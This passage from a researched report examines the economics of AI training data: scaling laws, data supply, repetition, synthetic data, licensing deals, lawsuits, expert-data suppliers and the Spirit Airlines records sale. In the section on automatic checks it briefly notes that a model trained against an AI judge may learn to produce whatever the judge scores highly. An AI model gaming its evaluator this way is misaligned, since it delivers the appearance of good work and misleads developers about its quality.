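N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because people's writing is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data.

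The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the formula's predictions for a model of that size trained on different amounts of data.

| Training tokens | Loss | Reduction in loss from the next million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.01 | 0.0003 |
| 10 billion | 2.42 | 0.00002 |
| 100 billion | 2.12 | 0.000001 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.00000003 |
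| 2.8 trillion | 1.91 | 0.00000001 |

Doubling Chinchilla's data would lower its loss by about 0.03, and small differences in loss can matter a lot. DeepMind had used the same amount of computing power to train an earlier model, Gopher, which was four times as large and trained on about a quarter of the data. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is roughly 0.05 lower than Gopher's. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher got 60%.

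A million tokens, about 800,000 words or ten novels, is probably more than most people ever post online. Adding that much text to Chinchilla's training data would lower the model's loss by about 0.00000003. A developer without that text could make up the difference by adding about 80,000 parameters to the model's 70 billion. To match the benefit of doubling the whole dataset, the developer would need a model about three and a half times as large.

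Data can therefore be very valuable in total while any one person's share is worth almost nothing. Suppose 1.4 million people each supplied a million tokens, and a developer paid each of them according to how much worse the model would be without their text. The payments would add up to the value of a 0.05 reduction in loss, even though growing the dataset from a billion tokens to 1.4 trillion had lowered the loss by more than 1. Payments fall similarly in Bergemann and colleagues' model of data markets, where adding one more person barely changes an average.

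The formula treats all tokens as interchangeable, which they aren't. If someone's million tokens were the only substantial text in an endangered language, they would hardly affect the average loss, but they could determine whether the model was useful to speakers of that language.

### How later fits changed the constants

The constants in the 2022 formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the curve again. They got

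loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The original fitting program stopped too early, and the published paper rounded the exponents. With the new constants, doubling Chinchilla's data lowers the loss by 0.017 instead of 0.029, and one person's million tokens lowers it by 0.00000002. The estimate of unavoidable loss is higher, which leaves less for extra data to remove.

The original paper also greatly overstated its precision. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying the precision reported for one of its results would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the chart again and found that the margin of error should have been more than forty times as wide.

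The practical advice has held up much better. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing the model and the dataset together, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula implied about 70, but the corrected one implies about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper left the sizes of its models ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed close to 20 under every interpretation.

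A different collection of text or a better training method will change the constants, but the pattern in the table doesn't depend on their exact values. Under either fit, one more person's text is worth almost nothing to a developer who already has a trillion tokens.

### Why the value of data can rise again

A scaling law describes one method of training and one measure of success. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that such a narrow view understates data's value. Once a model has learned a task well, more data adds little. But better methods may then make a harder and more valuable task possible, and the same data, or more of it, becomes valuable again.

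Existing data can become much more valuable when someone invents a new way to use it, as happened with records of protein structures. Biologists had spent decades collecting them before DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, calls those databases essential for training AlphaFold.

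Small improvements can also become more valuable as models take on longer jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of these jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 61%. Data that halved the errors would be worth much more to someone who wanted the whole job done than to someone who wanted a single step done.

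Better methods can raise the value of data, but they can just as easily lower it. If a model can look up a fact, its developer has less need to train it on that fact. A method that let a model learn as much from half the text would make the other half less useful.

It also does little for someone who has only ordinary text to offer. It helps people who have data for a task that models are just starting to learn, because developers have little data for that task and each addition improves the model more. In the Chinchilla formula, adding a million tokens lowers the loss about 10,000 times as much when the developer has a billion tokens as when it has 1.4 trillion.

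### How much text there is

Developers would care more about losing data if they were about to run out of it. The usual estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first predicted that developers would use up the high-quality text by 2024. Epoch AI revised this in June 2024, estimating the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

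The estimate rose so much because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be at least as useful as books and scientific papers. This multiplied the estimated stock of good text by five. Experiments had also shown that a model could train on the same text several times, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The 300 trillion tokens therefore include repeated use of the same text, and the amount of distinct text is probably nearer 60 trillion to 150 trillion tokens. *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, kept the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and Epoch AI does not appear to have revised it since.

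Datasets have been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, so even a tenfold uncertainty about the stock of data changes the date when they would reach its size by only about two years and four months. At that rate, a dataset of 22 trillion tokens, the size used for K2-Horizon, would reach 100 trillion in a year and a half and 1,000 trillion in just under four years.

Hiring people to write more text would be far too expensive. At an assumed ten cents a word, 22 trillion tokens would cost about $1.8 trillion. Fortune (2024) reported that Epoch AI's study concluded that paying millions of people to write text was unlikely to be economical.

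Images, audio and video would extend the supply of training data. With these included, Epoch AI estimates that the supply will be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The conversion to tokens is rough, however, and video may not teach a model what developers want it to learn from text.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. Each pass through a dataset is called an epoch. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model trains on each token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, so researchers have had to work out separately how much a repeated token is worth.

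Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training for up to about four epochs, or passes through the same text, was nearly as good as training on the same total amount of new text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models that had seen only new text. They converted the results into equivalent amounts of new text, much as Valavi and colleagues did for old data.

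A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one, so a second pass through the data is almost as good as new data. The value then fell. The average repeated token was worth half as much as a new one after about four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, five epochs on a billion tokens of text would be as good as one epoch on three billion.

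Repetition costs less when a model has plenty of distinct text for its size. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss, compared with using only new text, was close to

0.0203 × ((R − 1) × N/U)^1.07,

where R is the number of epochs and U is the number of distinct tokens. (They measured loss in bits per byte of text, so the figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's.) Four epochs cost a model about 0.012 if it has 5 distinct tokens per parameter, but only about 0.001 if it has 50. This is encouraging for developers of small models, who often train them on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. A developer who keeps enlarging the model without finding more text will be able to repeat it fewer times.

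Repeating training data too many times can make a model worse. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those runs did worse than the single pass. With 500 million distinct tokens, they predicted that the best model would have 164 million parameters and train for 5.3 epochs, and that more computing power would make the result worse. Training on one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next was also much worse than going through the whole dataset each time.

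### Spending more computing power on the same text

Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe, and a different recipe can push the limit back. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They started with 200 million tokens from the web. As expected, their models got worse with too many epochs or too many parameters, because they memorized the text instead of learning patterns it shared with other text.

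Kim and colleagues then made two changes. First, they strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that discourages a model from memorising by repeatedly pulling its parameters towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept getting better. Second, they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, since each model tends to learn different patterns.

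The researchers estimated that the original recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combination, even with unlimited computing power. The original recipe already repeated its data, so this gain is in addition to any from repetition. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but the researchers trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

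They got an even better result when they further trained an existing model on mathematical web pages. A group of models that repeatedly used 4 billion tokens beat the standard method with all 73 billion. The researchers put this at a 17.5-fold saving in data.

These experiments are small. K2-Horizon used about 100,000 times as much text as the main experiment, and the factor of 5.17 depends on extrapolating curves to models of infinite size. Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that the gain would persist with more data, but confirming this would require a much larger experiment. Even then, a factor of 5.17 would equal only about 20 months of dataset growth at the recent rate.

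Making models larger also has a limit. Under the Chinchilla formula, increasing the size of a 70-billion-parameter model could lower its loss by at most 0.08. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger models could make up for a fixed stock of text until developers had used about 100 times as much computing power, after which progress would level off.

### Rewriting text

A developer can also use a model to rewrite existing text, for example by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. This presents each fact in several forms without adding new facts, so a model trained on the result is less likely to memorise the wording.

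In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tested whether its Kimi K2 model learned more from rewritten copies of a text than from repeats of the original. It trained versions of the model on Wikipedia-style text and then asked them short factual questions. The version trained ten times on the original text answered about 24% correctly. The version trained ten times on one rewritten copy answered about 27% correctly, and the version trained once on each of ten different rewritten copies answered about 29% correctly. All three were trained on roughly the same amount of text, so the improvement came from the variety.

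Rewriting has limits too. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts repeated and paraphrased text into an equivalent amount of new text. Its formula gives each method a ceiling, set as a multiple of the original dataset's size. If the ceiling were five, for example, no number of paraphrases of a billion tokens could be worth more than five billion new ones. Old text had a similar ceiling in Valavi and colleagues' proof.

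### Do models degrade on their own output?

Models can also write new text from scratch, in practically unlimited amounts. According to *AI in 2030*, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. The dispute is over whether training on model-written text makes models worse.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues, is the best-known warning. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. Each generation was worse than the last. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Rare facts and expressions vanish first because each model seldom produces them, which leaves few examples in the next model's training data.

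*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. When the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse.

An example shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose you estimate the average height in a town by measuring 100 people. The next person can't measure anyone, so they draw 100 imaginary heights centred on your estimate and average them. The person after that does the same, using the new estimate. The table shows the expected squared error as a multiple of yours.

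| Generation | Each uses only the latest 100 heights | Each adds 100 heights and keeps all the earlier ones | Every height is a new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The error grows without limit if each generation discards the old heights, but never exceeds 1.65 if each generation keeps them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues are therefore right that collapse is avoidable. However, avoiding collapse is a much lower standard than replacing human data. The imaginary heights in the third column never make the estimate better than the original 100 measurements did, while the real heights in the last column make it a hundred times better.

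Both experiments also leave out the filtering that developers routinely do. Someone who removes the imaginary heights that are obviously wrong adds knowledge that the estimate didn't contain. Developers can similarly discard generated text that fails a test or that a stronger model judges to be poor. How much this helps depends on the quality of the test.

Current evidence favours mixing human and synthetic data. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, observes in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that training on purely synthetic data often gives worse results than training on a mixture that keeps some human data. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) conclude that developers can partly substitute computing power for data by generating text, but that this can't fully replace varied real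 data for unusual cases and new subjects. Neither work measures how much human data a mixture needs, so they don't show how harmful a shortage would be.

### Learning from tasks with automatic checks

Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it, as with the mathematics and programming exercises developers use in post-training. The model writes its own training material, but the check keeps it from simply learning its own mistakes.

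Training a model through practice on problems with checkable answers requires little material from people. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of checkable material from people, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while practising on it. That is roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human one. In an early version that had no worked examples to imitate, practice raised the share of correct answers on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%.

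Reinforcement learning can also make models better at solving problems than the people who supplied them, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Training on paraphrased textbooks can't do this. Forethought argues that a shortage of good web text held AI back in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace of progress.

Many tasks have no reliable check, which limits this approach. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but not that a eulogy is moving or a business plan is sound. Developers can use another model to judge such work, but the model being trained may then learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, and the judge learned how to score from earlier data.

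There is also disagreement about how far skills carry over from one kind of practice task to another. Forethought describes this transfer as still fairly limited. If it stays that way, developers will need to build practice tasks for each part of each job they want a model to do. *AI in 2030* raises the related possibility that practice only makes a model better at finding good answers it could already have produced. On this view, human data would remain necessary for teaching a model anything really new.

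Automatic checking changes which data is scarce. A developer with a good automatic check no longer needs a million worked solutions, but it needs difficult problems with reliable answers. *AI in 2030* predicts that these problems will gain value as models improve, particularly for skills that are worth a lot of money. Easy problems lose value because a model learns nothing more from problems it always solves.

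### Data that still lacks a good substitute

Forethought distinguishes a shortage of quantity, where a developer wants more of the kind of data it already has, from a shortage of coverage, where none of its data demonstrates a particular skill. Repeating data, using stronger training recipes and rewriting text help only with quantity, because they all start from text the developer already has.

One gap is in data on how people do their work. The web is full of finished reports and spreadsheets, but it has few records of someone building a financial model step by step, noticing an error and going back to fix it. Forethought gives this example and another from AI research, where there is plenty of code but little that shows how a good researcher decides which experiment is worth running. It may take months to find out whether the choice was good, so an automatic check of such choices would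 be slow to build and use.

A model can reason about what it has learned, but it also can't produce new measurements this way. For example, it can't find out the structure of an unstudied protein by paraphrasing papers about other proteins. *AI in 2030* predicts that such data will be crucial when nothing similar can replace it and when collecting it takes specialist skills or equipment.

People rarely write about some subjects. Less popular programming languages have little public code, and models tend to be worse at them. Instructions for operating a particular factory machine may exist only in the heads of the people who use it. A developer could generate thousands of pages about the machine but would have no way of knowing which were true.

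These gaps may take less data to fill than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining suggest, because a model that already has broad knowledge needs fewer examples. Forethought expects future AI to learn new jobs from about as much experience as a person needs, or less. It calculates that 1,000 people who recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months would produce about 300 years of experience of a job. Its forecast depends on models learning much more efficiently than they do now, which may not happen soon.

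The people and companies that have this data also need to be willing to share it. Businesses often see their internal records as what sets them apart from competitors, and Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A developer that can't get the records can still hire experienced staff to recreate the work, as OpenAI did for its office tasks, but the result will leave out whatever they didn't think to include.

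## What AI developers pay for

AI developers still get much of their pretraining text free from the web, but they also buy data. As of April 2026, copyright owners and AI companies had made about 280 content licensing deals, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). Developers also pay experts to produce new material, and this work has become a bigger business than selling old archives.

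### How sellers set a price

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas group the deals by how the developer pays. Some sellers charge per item, which works for things that are easy to count. HarperCollins, for example, licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 a title and split the money equally with the authors. Other owners license a whole collection for a fixed period and usually remain free to license it to others.

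Labelling companies sell human work on existing data, such as marking up images or correcting a dataset. If the data doesn't exist, a developer can commission it, typically by paying an hourly rate for experts plus a fee to the company that recruits and checks them.

People hand over data for a free service, so they never see a price. Reddit's users posted under terms that later allowed the company to license their posts to Google, and developers that train on chat logs rely on a similar exchange. Free public collections such as Common Crawl keep prices down, because developers won't pay much for text similar to what they can download.

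The table shows some of the deals in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's appendix, which covers 2020 to 2025.

| Seller | Buyer | What the buyer got | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Newspaper archives and other content | Over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit | Google | A feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20 million to $25 million a year |
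| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year |
| Shutterstock | Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple | Stock images and video | $25 million to $30 million per deal, over several years |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title |
| Freepik | Unnamed AI companies | About 200 million stock images | About $6 million, or 2 to 4 cents an image |
| Video creators | OpenAI and Meta | Unpublished footage | $1 to $4 a minute, about $5 million in total |

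Some of these prices are hard to interpret. OpenAI's payment to News Corp includes credits for using OpenAI's models, which probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. Several deals also cover more than training. For instance, Google's payment to Reddit also gives Google posts for its search engine.

Buyers struggle to compare datasets because they can't judge one without examining it, and they may be able to copy it once they have. Examining a dataset also won't show whether the seller had the right to sell it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think these problems are why companies negotiate each deal separately and often go through intermediaries. Their flow chart of 78 deals shows a fairly concentrated market.

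*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a buyer train a small model on a sample, measure the improvement and use it to estimate how much the full dataset would improve a large model. Jia, Oala and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how well such estimates carry over to other kinds of data and more complex tasks.

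### Who receives the money

The people who made the data usually get nothing from these deals. Of the 24 major deals in the appendix, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count only seven that pay the original creators. They say the other 17 reward only intermediaries, but this is slightly overstated, because they mark three of those as unclear in their table, and another is Salesforce's takeover of a software company, which has no obvious creators to pay.

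Jia and colleagues collected 73 public data deals and found six that mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. Only one of the six had a published amount, $2,500. The deals with a known price totalled at least $677.3 million, but 57 of the 73 had no published price, so the true total could be far higher. Reddit's data licences brought in $203 million by early 2024, and the volunteers who wrote the posts received none of it.

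An individual creator has little to bargain with, since a developer with millions of books hardly needs one more. Negotiating with each author would also cost more than most books are worth to the developer. Journalists at *Le Monde* did better by bargaining through their union, which won them 25% of what the newspaper earns from its AI deals.

### The price of a lawsuit

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement was about how Anthropic had obtained its copies, so $3,000 is not the going rate for training on a book. In June the judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some uses of a work without permission. He also ruled that fair use did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from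 pirated copies. The settlement requires the company to delete the pirated copies.

If these books had cost $20 each, Anthropic could have bought them all for $10 million. On that assumption, nearly all of the $1.5 billion was the price of legal risk. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so Anthropic could have owed as much as $75 billion for 500,000 books.

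HarperCollins's licence costs $5,000 per book, $2,000 more than the settlement, but a developer has to decide whether to buy it before knowing how a court will rule. If a court could make the developer pay $150,000 for a book, the licence is worth buying when the chance of that is above one in 30.

Developers can't remove the risk by licensing everything. At $5,000 per 100,000-word book, licensing the 22 trillion tokens used to pretrain K2-Horizon's models would cost about $880 billion. Jurcys and Fenwick recount that in 2025 President Trump called paying for every book and article "not doable". It makes more sense for developers to license from owners who are likely to sue, or who have material they can't get elsewhere.

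Many owners do sue, and Jurcys and Fenwick cite a tracker that had counted 97 American copyright cases against AI companies by late March 2026. Some disputes end in a licence. According to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, and Warner Music did the same with the music generators Suno and Udio. In such deals the developer is paying partly for the owner to drop its claims, so the price can overstate what the content adds to a model.

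### Paying for answers as well as archives

A developer can train a model on an article, or it can let a chatbot look the article up to answer a user's question. Payment is shifting towards the second use. Rob Kelly, who hosts a podcast about media and AI, has logged 99 licensing deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he estimates that training is the main purpose of about 40% to 50% of deals today. In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals included training.

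These two figures measure slightly different things, because a deal can include training without being mainly about it. Kelly's percentages are also shares of deals, not of dollars. He once ran a content licensing business, so his view that the money is moving towards live answers is informed, but few contracts show how much of the price is for each use.

There are good reasons to expect the shift, though. A developer that has already trained on an archive has little reason to pay for it again, but it needs current news to answer questions about recent events. Publishers also have more bargaining power over new articles, because they can try to block a developer's software from reading them but can't remove old articles from a model that has already learned from them.

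Tobitt notes that publishers' deals commonly let chatbots consult their articles when answering users. Publishers can charge for this live access by use. In 2026 Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon that covers the Nova model and Alexa assistant. News Corp signed a deal worth up to $50 million a year that lets Meta use its content in AI products.

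Some companies want new customers more than they want a fee. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI that puts a button for requesting a quote in the chatbot's answers. If someone asks about a leaking pipe, Yelp may gain a lead for a plumber. Kelly expects the *New York Times* to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on similar terms, with subscriptions and recipes sold in the chatbot's answers.

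He thinks developers will buy more training data. He rejects the claim that models have run out of material to learn from, pointing out that people record more of the world every year.

### Experts and practice tasks

Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to judge models' answers and produce training material. The technology news site The Information saw a financial document that put Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of The Information's report.

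Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or about $400 million in six months. That is well over half of the disclosed value of all the deals that Jia and colleagues found. So individuals can earn substantial sums from training data, but only as pay for new work. A doctor can refuse to spend an afternoon correcting a model's diagnoses unless paid, but has no way to charge for medical advice already posted online.

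Investors expect the business to keep growing. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). This is partly a sales pitch, since Mercor sells that knowledge. In September Snorkel AI, another supplier, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

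Revenue figures for these companies also need careful interpretation. Mercor's "annualised" revenue reached $2 billion in June, which is that month's revenue of about $167 million multiplied by 12. A single large project can inflate such a figure, and customers can leave. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in the spring, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote that Mercor lost that customer because of the breach. A smaller supplier, OOAK, which sells real company records, says its annualised revenue has passed $100 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*.

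Mercor bought Deeptune because Deeptune designs reinforcement learning environments. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, describes a shift in part of the industry from labelling fixed datasets for pretraining to providing services for post-training, including environments. More than 35 startups sell environments, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm puts the usual price of an imitation website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

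Even 500 websites at that price would cost only $10 million. A convincing copy of a complicated product costs much more. One person told Barber and Denain that an imitation of Slack could cost around $300,000. The tasks are often a larger expense. Most cost $200 to $2,000 each, and an environment like the imitation of Excel can hold hundreds of them. At $1,000 each, 300 tasks would cost as much as the imitation of Slack.

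Suppliers argue that cheap tasks are a false economy because training on a task costs more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens each time. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. A developer that saved $500 by buying a task with a faulty grading program could waste several times as much on computing. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and a developer's own cost per token may be well below $15 per million. At $3 per million, the total for five runs would be $480, and buying the task could easily cost more than training on it.

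An exclusive task costs four or five times as much as one the seller can offer to several developers. This is roughly what you would expect if the seller could otherwise have found four or five buyers. Since developers pay the extra, they probably also place some value on keeping a task from their competitors.

Like news, tasks lose value, but they lose it because models get better at them. Developers may drop a task once the model gets it right about 70% of the time. They then need harder tasks, so a supplier can keep selling to the same customer. The supply of good tasks is often the bottleneck. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had used a chatbot to do it.

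### How much developers spend on data

Nobody publishes a reliable total for what AI developers spend on data. *Feeding the machine*, a Verge article from December 2025, reported rough estimates from investors and people in the industry that AI labs spent more than $10 billion on data that year, with about five companies accounting for nearly all of it.

The $10 billion estimate is hard to reconcile with suppliers' revenue. Scale AI, a large labelling company, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. If it had met that target, its revenue and Mercor's would have made up about a quarter of the $10 billion. Other suppliers and developers' own data teams could account for much of the rest, but the estimate may be too high. Chinese developers add to the demand. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate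 that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up the 2024 revenue of the main labelling companies and found that it was 3.1 times what developers had spent on computing to train that year's leading models. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model with about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing. Zhu and Kang assume that each example cost $100, which would bring the data to $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the computing. The $100 figure would be far too high if another model had produced the examples.

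The larger problem is that the comparison includes only the final training run of each model. Developers use most of their research computing for other work, such as experiments and training models they never release. OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of it, according to Epoch AI. If the share was similar at other developers, labelling would have cost about 30% as much as research computing, instead of three times as much. Even 30% may be too high, because labelling companies also have customers who don't develop leading models.

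More recent figures also suggest that computing costs more. Epoch AI calculated from press reports that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. In September 2025 the company was reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following 12 months, or about a quarter of what it spent on training in 2025. OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost around $19 billion in 2026, and Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments.

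Anthropic has since made much larger plans, committing to buy roughly $800 billion of computing over the coming years, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Much of this will go towards running models for customers rather than training them, but no data supplier has reported anything close to that amount.

Developers therefore spend a lot on data, but less than on computing. It is unclear whether data costs them closer to a twentieth or a third of what they spend on research computing.

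### Why consumer profiles are missing

None of the 24 deals in Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's appendix is for the consumer profiles that brokers sell to advertisers. The most common types of data in Jia and colleagues' list are news, images, academic work and material that users posted online. Both lists cover only public deals, and some brokers have told California that they sell to AI developers, so there may be unannounced purchases. But if profiles were important for training, you would expect at least a few public deals for them.

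Price can't be what deters AI developers from buying personal data. In 2013, a person's age, sex and location cost $0.0005. If those facts take up ten tokens, a million tokens of them would cost $50. Microsoft paid about $40,000 per million tokens for HarperCollins's books.

A model can learn more from a conversation than from a personal profile. A profile that reads "female, 34, Ohio, dog owner, income $60,000 to $75,000" contains hardly any language and no reasoning. A model trained on millions of such lines would get good at producing plausible profiles, and might pick up that dog owners are more common in some places than others, something a page of statistics could also show. If the same woman describes her dog's limp in a forum post and a vet explains which causes to rule out first, a model can learn from the exchange how people describe a problem, how a vet weighs the possibilities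 and how to explain them to a worried owner. The training data doesn't need to identify the woman, though a company advertising dog food would need to know who she is.

Tempus, a health technology company, is receiving $200 million over three years for anonymised patient and genetic data, the closest any deal in the appendix comes to personal records. A medical model can learn from patient records because they can show which treatment a doctor chose and how the patient responded, information that a broker's list of people with diabetes lacks.

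Personal details can also create legal problems for a developer, such as when a chatbot recites someone's address. Developers mostly ignored lists of basic personal facts when they were almost free, so an even lower price would be unlikely to interest them.

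## Personal and workplace records as training data

AI developers have shown little interest in lists of names and ages, but some will pay for the messages people write at work. The best-documented example is Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that went bankrupt for the second time and stopped flying on 2 May 2026.

### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit Airlines auctioned its internal records in August. Google won with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor, which recruits experts to train models, came second with $7.5 million (Bomey, 2026, *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Counting only these, Google paid about 1.7 cents per email or message.

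The true price per message must be lower, because the $10 million also bought calendars, spreadsheets, audits, presentations and financial databases. GW Media Relations' *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) also lists about 30 million lines of code and more than 175,000 employee records going back to 1986.

The messages may still be worth more than 1.7 cents each to Google, since the winner of an auction only has to beat the next bidder. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that a counterbid had topped Google's offer. The counterbid, apparently $12.5 million from the company micro1, would have raised the ceiling to 2.1 cents per message. The court still approved the sale to Google at $10 million.

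If the average email is 200 tokens long and the average Teams message is 20, the archive's messages would contain 30 billion tokens, and Google would have paid at most $330 per million. That is several times the $50 that a million tokens of ages, sexes and locations would have cost in 2013, but less than a hundredth of what Microsoft paid per million tokens for HarperCollins's books. Thirty billion tokens is very little for pretraining. K2-Horizon's developers used about 700 times as much, so Google presumably wanted the messages for their content rather than their volume.

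Google was willing to pay $10 million even though the sale left out 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million records from Spirit's loyalty programme, the records an advertiser would want most. Consumer privacy rules would have made those records difficult to sell, so we can't conclude that Google had no use for them.

### The dispute over employees' privacy

CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction* reports that members and staff of the Association of Flight Attendants discovered the auction plan in the bankruptcy filings, and that the union's complaint delayed the final decision. The union pointed out that the agreement protected customers' personal data but did not mention employees', although the archive contained far more confidential information about employees.

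Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because a third party would remove it first. Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, reported that the union wanted everything that could identify a worker removed but did not try to stop the sale. Its president also complained that Spirit was selling the flight attendants' data while still owing them for unused holiday and sick leave.

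Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at EPIC, which supported the union in court, describe the risks to workers in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*. The archive listed payroll records and tax forms, and the messages could reveal who had tried to organise colleagues, who was ill and what religion someone followed. Under the original terms, Google alone would have nominated the company that de-identified the data (removed or replaced the details that identify people). Google promised not to re-identify anyone, but employees were not party to the contract and could not have enforced that promise.

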